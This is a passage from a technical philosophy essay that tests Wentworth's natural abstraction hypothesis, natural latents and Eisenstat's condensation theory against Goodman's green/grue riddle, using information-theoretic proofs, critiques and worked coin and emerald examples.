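Colour is an awkward case for discreteness because hue varies continuously, so one could move the border between green and blue slightly. One reader raised a similar worry about image compression, where the best palette of 100 colours changes slightly with the picture and the method. Wentworth answered that clustering methods also differ slightly over where the clusters lie, but whether they find two clusters or six is a discrete difference. On this view, small variations in "green" are harmless because they all classify a typical emerald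 the same way. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* treats naturalness as a matter of degree, with a concept being more natural the more strongly it is favoured by the inductive biases of algorithms that learn our universe efficiently. Green could then be more natural than grue, much as it is for Lewis, but the ranking would again depend on learners.

### The argument in steps

One can build an argument for objective projectibility from these claims as follows.

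1. The environment has low-dimensional summaries that carry nearly all the usable information about its distant or future parts.
2. Capable learners of many kinds find these summaries and use them.
3. The summaries form an approximately discrete set.
4. Green, or the physical property that underlies it, is among the summaries of an environment with emeralds in it.
5. Grue is not among them.
6. If one of two conflicting predicates corresponds to such a summary and the other does not, the first is projectible and the second is not.
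7. Therefore green is projectible and grue is not, because of how the environment is, and capable learners will tend to agree about this.

Wentworth asserts the first three premises. His slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, present low dimension as an empirical finding and add that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does. He is more tentative about which learners converge. On AXRP he said that the mathematics did not yet address the question, though he expected learners under selection pressure to converge.

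The premise that green is among the summaries is only implied. *Interoperable High Level Structures* gives the nearest support, an example in which one can tell a car's colour from any of many small parts of its body, so a mind might treat the colour as a natural concept. This example concerns one object's colour, whereas Goodman asked about a colour shared by separate stones, some of which nobody has seen.

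The exclusion of grue has even less direct support. *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* uses a version of grue in which a thing is green during some intervals and blue during others, and it describes worlds with different suns where grue or bleen is the natural category. These examples make the exclusion of grue a claim about our environment that needs evidence, though they don't show that grue is natural here.

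The link between summaries and projectibility (premise 6) comes from Goodman's problem, not from Wentworth's hypothesis. The link is plausible for energy, since a quantity that helps to predict later states is one we would want to project. But a summary can carry information about the future without staying the same. If every green stone turned blue at T and every blue one turned green, we could still predict a stone's colour after T from its colour today, provided we knew about the swap.

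Premise 2 is needed only for the claim that learners will agree. No premise covers how learners could know before T that green is among the summaries and grue is not.

### What the theorems support

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's programme in 2023, after discussing their understanding of it with him. They found many of its claims plausible but thought the theorems supported those claims less than readers might suppose.

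The critics' main example was the telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. As the chain continues, some information about the first variable may be lost, but what remains eventually passes from link to link with almost no further loss. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary. The critics replied that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every link copies a million-bit message perfectly, the theorem still applies, and the summary is the entire message.

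Wentworth conceded the point. He said he had been overexcited and had claimed too much, because intuitions from physics had led him to treat perfectly preserved information as low-dimensional in practice, which he now thought was arguably false in general. The first premise of the argument for projectibility therefore rests on examples such as gases, gears and circuits, and on the success of science. These are decent evidence for the premise but don't prove it.

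Another of their objections bears directly on grue. Suppose two particles are either both at position +1 or both at −1. Each position then determines the other, so the two variables share information. But one can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The distance is always zero, so these two variables share no information. Which summaries a system has may therefore depend on how one divides it into variables.

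Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which makes some divisions much more reasonable than others, and that recoding each local piece separately does not affect the abstractions. Jenner doubted that this was enough, since physicists regularly use midpoints. Even if Wentworth is right about particles, his answer implies that the amount of shared information can't by itself favour green over grue. Translating a record from "green" and "blue" into "grue" and "bleen" also recodes each stone separately, using only its colour and whether someone examined it before T.

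The critics also complained that the theorems deal with infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone nearby, but noise would wipe out any trace of it in another galaxy, so the useful abstractions are those that survive over moderate distances. They also noted the lack of major published experiments. Wentworth had reported that his attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, basically failed, and that an attempt in an image-generating neural network went better.

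Soares reviewed the work in the same year and was harsher, although he shared the hope behind it and had reached a version of it independently. He tested one of Wentworth's theorems on simple cases and found that it applied only to infinitely many variables, with no usable version for finitely many. He objected that we could therefore learn nothing from it about a concept such as "window", since there are only finitely many windows. He thought someone could probably repair the theorem, but that Wentworth had oversold it. Wentworth agreed that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

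Later work has made the most progress on this last problem. Wentworth's theory of natural latents, which are summaries that satisfy two precise conditions, applies to finite collections of variables and tolerates small errors. But there is still no general account of which quantities survive in an arbitrary system. *Maybe Insensitive Functions* calls for a way to take any function that predicts later states from earlier ones and measure how sensitive each quantity is to missing details, but doesn't supply one.

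Convergence is also hard to test with today's AI systems. A comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post proposing a rival to Wentworth's view, points out that learners, often humans, generate the datasets that other learners train on. If two neural networks both learn "green" from captions that people wrote, they may agree only because the word is already entrenched among people.

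## When two learners must share a summary

Two learners can make identical predictions and still explain their data with different hidden variables. If there were no limit to how different these variables could be, we would have little reason to expect capable learners to find the same summaries. Wentworth and David Lorell proved one such limit in *Natural Latents* (September 2025). If a summary satisfies two conditions, then the hidden variables of any learner who makes the same predictions contain enough information to determine it, provided those variables fully explain how the parts of the data are related.

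### Mediation and redundancy

Two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two batches of coin tosses or the states of a gas at two times. Each model also contains latent variables, which Alice and Bob choose separately. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.

A latent variable M mediates between the observables if they are conditionally independent given M. For example, the coin tosses are independent once we know which coin was drawn from the bag. When the independence is only approximate, the error is I(X₁; X₂ | M), the average number of bits that X₁ provides about X₂ once M is known. This is zero when mediation is exact.

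A latent variable R is redundant if one can work it out from either observable alone. This means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour, R, is roughly redundant, since either patch shows it. The error is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one patch, measured by the conditional entropy H(R | X₁) or H(R | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant latent a "redund". A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund.

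Whether a latent is natural can depend on how much data each observable contains. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses of the same coin, the coin's identity mediates perfectly between them, but one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. With batches of 20 tosses, the uncertainty falls to about 0.00001 bits, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent. *Natural Latents* recommends grouping data like this because the theorems' error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

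### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redund over the same observables, then M determines R. M is like the only pipe between X₁ and X₂. The information in R is present at both ends, so it must have passed through the pipe.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose M has the value m. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one of the observables. But both are equal to R. Given m, then, R is independent of itself, and for every value r

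P(R = r | m) = P(R = r | m) × P(R = r | m).

Only the probabilities 0 and 1 equal their own squares. One value of R therefore has probability 1 given m, so anyone who knows M can work out R.

A similar argument works with errors. The uncertainty about R given M splits into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁).

The last term is at most H(R | X₁), since knowing M as well can't increase the uncertainty. The term before it is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂), because X₁ can be informative about R only through its remaining connection with X₂ or through whatever X₂ leaves open about R. Adding these gives

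H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

If the mediation error is at most ε₁ and each redundancy error is at most ε₂, then M determines R to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

A natural latent N is a redund, so every other mediator determines it, and N contains the least information that any mediator can. N is also a mediator, so it determines every other redund and contains the most information that any redund can. If N′ is another natural latent over the same observables, N and N′ therefore determine each other and can differ only in how they label their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, if all the errors are at most ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

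### Translation between learners

Alice may not know how Bob thinks, but she may want a guarantee that her latent is a function of his. She has that guarantee if her latent is natural, because a natural latent is a function of every mediator, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the first observable, X₁, as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

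The result has three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observables.
2. They divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
3. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent in Alice's model, and independent given Bob's latent in Bob's model.

The theorem's error terms cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not disagreement about predictions, and someone who projects green disagrees with someone who projects grue about every stone first examined after T. The theorem also assumes that the learners agree on how to divide the data into variables. This is a substantial assumption, since dividing the data arguably already applies some concepts. Assumption 3 excludes a Bob who keeps track of too little, but allows one who keeps track of far too much, such as by memorising everything.

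The theorem does not imply that Bob uses Alice's summary, or even that he has it in a convenient form. If he has memorised the first batch of tosses, he could calculate which coin it was, but he may never have done so. If his records are encrypted, the calculation could be impossibly slow. Wentworth's own example of a system that encrypts its inputs had raised this problem for the convergence claim, and the theorem doesn't solve it. *Natural Latents* suggests, plausibly but without proof, that a learner with limited capacity to pass information along will tend to use the smallest sufficient summary, and that a learner who must cope with losing some inputs will tend to track what is redundant.

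Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to changes of scientific theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory makes the same predictions and explains every connection between the parts. Any natural latent of the old theory is then a function of the new theory's variables, however unfamiliar those are. A scientist can therefore check today whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory, as long as the new theory keeps the relevant predictions.

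### Two batches of coin flips

*Natural Latents* works through one numerical example. Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether most flips were heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias, meaning its chance of heads, mediates perfectly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly a redund, because Carol can read it exactly from the first batch and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell calculated this figure by summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of head counts, and they checked it with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. About 6% of the possible biases are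 in that range, and each leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty, which gives roughly 0.06 bits.

According to the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 bits, or about 0.12. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, we can count the two redundancy errors separately and lower the bound to 0.058 bits.

A learner who thinks in biases can nearly always predict what a learner who thinks in medians will report. The reverse isn't true, because the median is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.94 bits. If most of the first batch came up heads, the bias could still be 0.55 or 0.95, and the exact head count is strong evidence about which.

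The bias has a different weakness, which is that no finite batch of data can determine all of its infinitely many digits. This applies even to the intuitive example of a natural latent that *Natural Latents* gives, the bias of a die estimated from two batches of 500 rolls. One could round Carol's bias to one of ten equal intervals. A batch of 1,000 flips then leaves roughly 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the interval, and the two batches still share about 1 bit of information once the interval is known. If two learners round at different places, the theorem guarantees only that each can work out the other's interval to within about 1.6 bits, out of the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten equally likely intervals. More flips would reduce the uncertainty about the interval, but they would also reveal more about where the bias lies within it.

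The bag with two coins doesn't have this problem, because the coin's bias can't fall between the two possible values. Natural latents are therefore most exact when the underlying causes come in a few distinct types, which fits Wentworth's view that natural abstractions are discrete.

One response is to loosen the definition of redundancy, so that a latent qualifies if either observable alone is as informative about it as both together. The exact bias comes closer to meeting this standard, since the first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits about the bias and the second 1,000 add about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call these looser latents stochastic. They had used them in an earlier paper but found that they gave much less satisfying guarantees. They thought they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate strict one does too. The online version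 of *Natural Latents* now carries a correction reporting a fatal flaw in that proof and describing the problem as still open.

### When no natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent, because no variable satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Redundancy requires that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), so that either observable is enough to compute the latent exactly. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ are independent given this shared value, which must therefore account for all the dependence between them.

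Two single tosses of the coin from the bag fail this test. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so no function of one toss always matches a function of the other unless both functions are constant. A constant is a redund, but it isn't a mediator here because the tosses share 0.32 bits of mutual information. The coin's identity is a mediator but not a redund. So the tosses have no exact natural latent, even though the coin's identity is intuitively what they have in common.

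In other cases, a natural latent exists but is of little interest. When the observables are independent, any constant is a natural latent. When X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the natural latent is all of X₁. Natural latents, like the summaries in the telephone theorem, therefore need not be low-dimensional.

A gas does have an informative natural latent. At equilibrium, its separate regions all show nearly the same temperature, and their detailed states are nearly independent given that temperature. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the regions. Like the coin's bias, it is continuous, so the trade-off over rounding presumably applies to it too. The same reasoning works across time. If some part of a system's state almost never changes over a long period while everything else is thoroughly scrambled, the part that lasts is an approximate natural latent between the first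 state and the last. The total energy in Wentworth's box of billiard balls is an example.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single summary of everything a set of observables has in common. Data often have more structure than this. Suppose three crates of stones come from the same country, and two of them also came on the same ship. A latent readable from every crate does not include the ship, so it does not explain everything the two crates share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many summaries, each covering its own part of the data.

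*Condensation*, a November 2025 introduction to the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a known list, often several at a time, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. Once a visitor has asked everything, the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible for every combination of questions. Material on differential equations, for example, should be in one notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, the clerk would carry the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both.

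In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are random variables called given variables. They are much like the observables in Wentworth and Lorell's work, but need not be observed directly. The notebooks are latent variables, each with a set of tags. One must be able to reconstruct every given variable from the latents that have its tag. An algorithmic version measures the length of particular pieces of text instead of the entropy of random variables.

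A small example shows which kinds of summary are better under the theory. Suppose three crates come from the same country, which is equally likely to be Colombia or Zambia. A separate fair coin flip determines whether each crate is large or small. Each crate's record gives its country and size, so it contains 2 bits. We can keep a separate notebook for each crate, put everything in one notebook with all three crates' tags, or keep one country notebook with all three tags and a separate size notebook for each crate.

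| Crates asked about | Fewest bits possible | Separate notebooks | One notebook | Country and sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Only the bottom row matters for ordinary data compression, and there the single notebook does as well as any arrangement. Condensation requires good results in every row, and only the last of the three arrangements has them.

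The cost of answering a set of questions Q is called the conditioned score. Say that one latent is above another if it has all of the other's tags and at least one more. Whenever a clerk fetches a latent, the ones above it come too, so it need not repeat their contents. The conditioned score is therefore

the sum of H(Y | all latents above Y), over every latent Y that has a tag in Q.

The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the given variables in Q, which is the "fewest bits possible" in the table. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that minimum for every choice of Q.

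Perfection amounts to two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation. First, any single given variable must be enough to work out every latent that has its tag, just as any crate's record shows the country. Second, once all the latents above a particular latent are known, only the latents below it can add information about it.

Some data have no perfect condensation. Take two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but any two also determine the third, so the three together contain only 2 bits. A latent with more than one tag would have to be a function of each of two independent variables, so it would be constant. That leaves a separate latent for each variable. These latents take 3 bits, one more than the data contain, because no pair of variables shows the connection among all three.

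### The uniqueness theorem

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond closely. If Alice and Bob each have one, any latent in Alice's system, together with all the latents above it, determines the group with the same tags in Bob's system, and vice versa.

The proof repeats the argument that a mediator determines a redund. In the crate example, crate 1's record determines Alice's country notebook, and Bob's notebooks tagged for crate 1 determine that record. The same is true of crate 2's record and Bob's notebooks tagged for crate 2. These two groups of Bob's notebooks are independent given the notebooks they share, so the shared notebooks must determine Alice's country notebook. Repeating the step with crate 3 shows that Bob's notebooks with all three tags determine it.

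The theorem is about bundles of latents because individual latents can differ between learners. Instead of recording whether crate 1 is large, Bob might record whether it is "either large and Colombian or small and Zambian". This also takes 1 bit, and together with the country it gives the size. His system is also perfect, although this predicate is as contrived as "grue". The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob have the same information about crate 1 once they include the country, but it gives no reason to prefer her way of recording size to his.

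Agreement between natural latents is a special case. Given a natural latent N over several observables, we can file N under every tag and each observable under its own tag alone. The information used to answer a set of questions Q is then H(N) plus H(X | N) for each observable X in Q. Since the observables are independent given N, this total is the joint entropy of N and the observables in Q. Any one of those observables determines N, so the total equals the joint entropy of the observables alone, which is the minimum. The condensation is therefore perfect, and another natural latent N′ gives another perfect condensation. Nothing lies above a latent with every tag, so the bundles are just N and N′, and they determine each other as before.

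If two condensations are only nearly perfect, their latents correspond approximately. Information can leak from one notebook into neighbouring ones, so recovering one of Alice's bundles may require a somewhat larger collection of Bob's latents. Errors also accumulate, because the argument has a step for each extra tag and each step can add error. The theorem is most informative when the scores are close to the minimum and the latents have clearly different sets of tags.

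A random walk shows what can happen otherwise. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each equally likely to go left or right, and the given variables are the positions after each step. The position after step 500 is a good mediator, because the earlier and later positions are independent given it. One can then divide each half the same way, down to short stretches. This organises the data sensibly, but the choice of 500 is arbitrary, and Bob might start by dividing the walk at step 480. The position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy, and knowing the position at step 480 still leaves about 3.2. If Bob's finer divisions happen to include steps 498 and 502, the positions there leave only about 1 bit of uncertainty about the position at 500.

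So a few of Bob's latents together approximately fix each of Alice's, and a few of hers approximately fix each of his, but they don't match one to one. The walk fails the condition for a perfect condensation because the position at step 500 affects every later position but can't be recovered from a distant one. Relaxed versions of the theory require only that one can recover a latent from a large enough group of given variables. They restore one-to-one matching when the summaries have well-separated sets of tags, and otherwise give few-to-one relations like those between Alice's and Bob's latents. Physical systems with patterns at every scale, such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, are probably hard cases for the same reason. It is still unclear how much uniqueness the theory can establish for them.

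Condensation also has limits as an account of how learners think. *Condensation* points out that it ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Defining a good condensation also doesn't tell a learner how to find one. Eisenstat was more interested in what different agents have in common than in a universally correct way to represent things, but the theorem does pick out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, where a perfect condensation exists. Like the theorems about natural latents, this theorem applies only to learners who start with the same variables and the same probabilities for them.

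## Green and grue put through the natural latent test

The natural latent conditions are stated in probabilities, so we can test whether they favour green over grue on a small probability distribution for emeralds. The calculation below is new, though *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) uses a similar set-up with two single stones.

### Two batches of emeralds

Suppose all the stones in a batch have the same colour, either green or blue. Let X₁ be the colour of a batch that someone examines before T, and X₂ the colour of a batch that nobody examines until after T. The early batch is equally likely to be green or blue, as it might be for someone who has never seen an emerald. The late batch differs in colour from the early one with probability e.

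| Early batch | Late batch | Probability | In the grue language |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | (1 − e)/2 | grue, then bleen |
| blue | blue | (1 − e)/2 | bleen, then grue |
| green | blue | e/2 | both grue |
| blue | green | e/2 | both bleen |

If e = 0, the batches always match in colour. We can work out the shared colour from either batch, and once we know it, observing one batch gives us no more information about the other. The shared colour is therefore an exact natural latent containing 1 bit. If e = 1, the late batch always has the opposite colour to the early one, so the batches are either both grue or both bleen. Their shared grue status is then an exact natural latent, also containing 1 bit.

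The early batch is green half the time whatever the value of e, so we can't learn which of these situations we are in by looking at it. If it turns out to be green, the probability that both batches are green rises from (1 − e)/2 to 1 − e, and the probability that both are grue rises from e/2 to e. Both probabilities double, so the odds between them don't change. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same point about the full generalizations in *No Model, No Inference*. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green, so after those observations the green hypothesis is more probable than the grue hypothesis only if it was more probable beforehand.

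By contrast, the probability that the late batch is green starts at one half and becomes 1 − e after the early batch turns out green, so it rises only if e is below one half. Sober states this condition as a positive covariance between past and future colours. Here the covariance is (1 − 2e)/4. When e is one half, a green early batch still doubles the probability that both batches are green, from 25% to 50%, but the probability that the late batch is green stays at one half.

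### Changing the vocabulary

The last column of the table shows the records in the grue language. This translation only renames the values within each batch, so every entropy, mediation error and redundancy error stays the same.

The natural latent stays the same too. When e = 0, a grue-speaker finds that the two batches always have opposite labels, but can still work out the early batch's label from the late batch's. The shared 1-bit variable still explains the whole connection between the batches. The grue-speaker calls its two values "grue, then bleen" and "bleen, then grue", which an English speaker calls "green" and "blue".

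This improves on the earlier proposals. Gärdenfors's convexity rule favoured green on one choice of axes and grue on another, and the rule against predicates that mention a date gave different results in different languages. An English speaker and a grue-speaker who start from the distribution with e = 0 will both find that "green" is true of both batches or of neither, and that "grue" is always true of exactly one. So they will agree that "green" is the word to project from the early batch to the late one.

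The improvement has a drawback. The distribution with e = 0.01, written in terms of grue and bleen, has the same table of numbers as the distribution with e = 0.99 written in terms of green and blue. A test that ignores relabelling must therefore give both distributions the same score. It can't penalise a world for having a grue regularity instead of a green one, because the two regularities differ only by a relabelling of the late batch.

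So we need a value for e before we can use the test to decide whether grue corresponds to a natural latent. If e is close to 0, the batches have their colour in common. If e is close to 1, they have their grue status in common, which summarises them as well as colour does when e is close to 0.

### How the errors depend on e

For values of e between 0 and 1, all four outcomes are possible, and no exact natural latent exists except when e is one half and the batches are independent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post on natural latents, shows that even a little noise can eliminate an exact latent. Suppose two batches always match, except that one time in a hundred the second gets an independent random colour. They still share 0.955 of a possible 1 bit of information, but there is no longer any informative variable that one can read with certainty from each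 batch alone.

We therefore need an approximate latent, and an obvious candidate is the colour of the early batch. It mediates exactly, as either observable always does. One can read it from the early batch without error. The only error comes from trying to work it out from the late batch, which leaves an uncertainty of

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

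| e | Chance that the late batch is green after a green early batch | Redundancy error of the early colour, in bits | Information the batches share, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
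| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns read the same from top to bottom as from bottom to top, but the second column, which contains the predictions the riddle is about, does not.

The rows for one third and two thirds correspond to two of Neth's examples. A learner who knows nothing about emeralds might give equal probability to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each". This makes e one third, and after one green stone the learner gives the next a probability of two thirds of being green. Another learner might give equal probability to "both grue", "both bleen" and "one of each". This makes e two thirds, and after one green stone the learner expects the next to be blue. Both learners give the first stone an even chance of being green, and both spread their probabilities evenly over the possible counts.

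In these two rows the early colour is a poor natural latent. A constant does better because it has no redundancy error and leaves only 0.082 bits of the connection unexplained. A constant has the smaller error whenever e is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The first learner still projects green, and seems right to do so. So a predicate can be mildly projectible without any informative summary of the kind the theorem describes, which is a reason to read the proposed link as running only from summaries to projectibility.

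A better choice of latent would not break the symmetry between green and grue. With e = 0.1, for example, we could suppose that emeralds have a hidden typical colour, and that each batch independently departs from it about 5% of the time. This latent also mediates exactly. Observing either batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about it, whereas the early batch leaves no uncertainty about the early colour and the late batch leaves 0.469 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* reports that the hidden typical colour is the simplest exact mediator for such a pair, and that it contains 0.873 bits about the pair. With e = 0.9, the simplest exact mediator is a hidden typical grue status, from which each batch departs about 5% of the time, and it also contains 0.873 bits about the pair.

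The same is true of the limits on how natural any latent can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel to that post, measures each redundancy error as the information one observable adds about the latent once a learner has seen the other. It proves that the two errors add up to the information the latent contains about the pair, minus the information the observables share, plus any dependence between them that the latent leaves unexplained. For an exact mediator of our two batches, the total is therefore at least 0.873 − 0.531, or about 0.34 bits, whether e is 0.1 or 0.9. Any refinement of the test that depends only on entropies will give the same result in both cases.

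Requiring a learner to read the latent from both batches in the same way would not break the tie, because what counts as "the same way" depends on the vocabulary. For a green-speaker, the rule is constant in the green world, where "green" in either batch means that the latent has the value green. In the grue world, the green-speaker has to change rules, reading "green" in an early batch and "blue" in a late one as signs of the same value. A grue-speaker reads "grue" identically in both batches in the grue world, and would have to switch rules at T in the green world. The definition of redundancy allows a separate function for each observable, so it is neutral between the two languages.

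### The same latent with opposite predictions

Suppose two learners, Gwen and Bruno, have distributions with e = 0.01 and e = 0.99 respectively. Both use the early batch's colour as a latent, and under both distributions it mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of 0.081 bits. They compute it from the early batch by the same rule, so they always agree about its value, and translating between their latents is trivial.

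They now examine the early batch and find it green. Gwen assigns 99% probability to the late batch being green, and Bruno assigns 99% to its being blue.

A learner's model assigns probabilities to the values of the latent and links each value to the observables. Gwen and Bruno agree about the probabilities and about the link to the early batch. They disagree about the link to the late batch, and that link determines what they project. So knowing that two learners have the same summary of their records doesn't tell us what either expects to see next.

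Before seeing any emeralds, Bruno might be 99% sure that they are either all grue or all bleen, and 1% sure that they are either all green or all blue, with the two options in each pair equally likely. This would give the same distribution, so Bruno need not think that emeralds are coloured at random or that anything happens to them at T. Gwen might have the two percentages reversed, in which case the colour of a single late batch would settle the matter for both of them.

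Gwen and Bruno break one of the theorem's assumptions, because they don't give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂. The example still works if we change it so that the theorem applies. Suppose the emeralds examined before T are divided into two early batches, and both learners are certain that these have the same colour. They now agree completely about the early batches, and the shared colour is an exact natural latent between the batches. As the theorem guarantees, each learner's latent determines the other's. But *Natural Latents* allows the learners to disagree about further observables, including the late batch, which Gwen still expects to be green and Bruno still expects to be blue.

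In this version we could call the natural latent either "colour" or "grue status", since the two are the same for every stone examined before T. The theorem guarantees that capable learners with the same early records will share this variable, as long as their own latents fully explain the connection between the early batches. It does not determine which of the two names to carry over to the stones still in the ground.

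### What the theorem takes for granted

To apply the theorem to the early and late batches together, we have to assume that the learners already agree about e, the probability that unexamined emeralds differ from examined ones. But that probability is what Goodman asked about. Neth remarks that there is "something a bit alien" about how this works for a learner who updates by the rules of probability. Such a learner's prior distribution already contains a prediction for every possible record, so Gwen and Bruno disagreed about the late batch before either had seen an emerald.

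Learners who share evidence often come to agree. *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, a 2024 post, assumes that two learners converge on the same distribution for a row when they study the same spreadsheet, whose rows are independent samples from one source and whose columns are features. That assumption is reasonable when the spreadsheet is full, but in the emerald case it has a blank column. Let each row be a kind of gemstone, with one column for the colour of an early batch and another for the colour of a late batch, which is blank in every row until T. A million rows would show how common green is among early batches, but would give no direct evidence of how often the columns match.

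We could instead put all the batches in one column, in the order people examine them, and assume that every row comes from the same source. The early rows then do support a prediction about the late ones. But a grue-speaker could fill the column with "grue" and "bleen", make the same assumption about those entries, and predict blue for the late rows.

Neth shows that the conflict remains if we assume only exchangeability, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. Suppose there are three stones, T falls after the first, and a learner gives equal probability to each possible number of grue stones. The sequence green, blue, blue has probability one quarter, because all three stones are grue. The sequence blue, blue, green has the same colours but a probability of only one twelfth. This learner therefore violates exchangeability for colour, and a learner who spreads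 probability evenly over the number of green stones violates it for grue by the same amount. Neth thinks we may have a reason to prefer exchangeability for colour, which is that we are sampling at random and a stone's colour doesn't depend on when someone looks at it. This seems a good reason, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it assumes something about emeralds that Bruno rejects.

The theorem would be more useful if it needed only approximate agreement, since learners rarely have exactly the same probabilities. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* hoped for a result of this kind, under which a human and a much more capable AI would have matching concepts wherever the AI's predictions were not much more accurate. But comparing past accuracy would not separate Gwen from Bruno, because until T they make identical predictions about everything anyone observes.

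Two learners whose distributions approximately agree can still have very different natural latents, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed in 2024. Its example is a communication channel that takes in a million random bits. One hypothesis is that the channel copies the bits perfectly, so the natural latent between input and output is the entire message. The other is that the output is unrelated noise, so the natural latent is a constant. Each learner is nearly certain of a different hypothesis but gives the other hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is then only about 50 bits, which is small for a system with two million bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

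This measure is the average evidence that the observations would provide for the correct distribution over the other one. For Gwen and Bruno it is about 6.5 bits, all of which would come from the late batch. In the channel example, learners whose distributions are close by this measure have very different latents. Gwen and Bruno have the same latent but make opposite predictions. Agreement about latents therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about predictions, or the reverse, unless the learners' distributions are exactly the same or close in some stricter sense.

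*Minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that learners with different distributions make different predictions, so they could in principle settle the difference by experiment. For the channel, they can send a message and see what comes out. For emeralds, they have to examine a stone after T, because any stone they dig up before then becomes part of the early batch.

The theorem can identify the regularity in a given distribution and show that learners who use that distribution must be able to recover the regularity from their own latents. But the distribution has to include the step from examined emeralds to unexamined ones before the theorem applies, so the theorem can't justify that step.

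### The true distribution

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that this objection uses the wrong distribution. The hypothesis was meant to be about the world, and Bruno's guess about emeralds is mistaken. The test should therefore use the true value of e, whatever Bruno believes. If unexamined emeralds are in fact like examined ones, then colour is the natural latent between the batches.

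*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* lists a version of this idea among its possible repairs. One could assume that the environment follows some "true distribution", and that learners look for latents that, as far as they can tell, are approximately natural under it. This would change the theory, because the existing theorem requires the observables to be independent given the latent only according to the learner's own model, as a reply under the online version of *Natural Latents* confirms. Colour therefore counts as a natural latent in Gwen's model, and grue status in Bruno's, whatever the stones are like. Under a single true distribution, at most one of them is right about the regularity.

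This is the best reply available, and it fits Wentworth's original argument, in which energy was special because of how the particles in a gas move. It also doesn't require facts about the future, because the stones in the late batch are probably already in the ground and have a colour.

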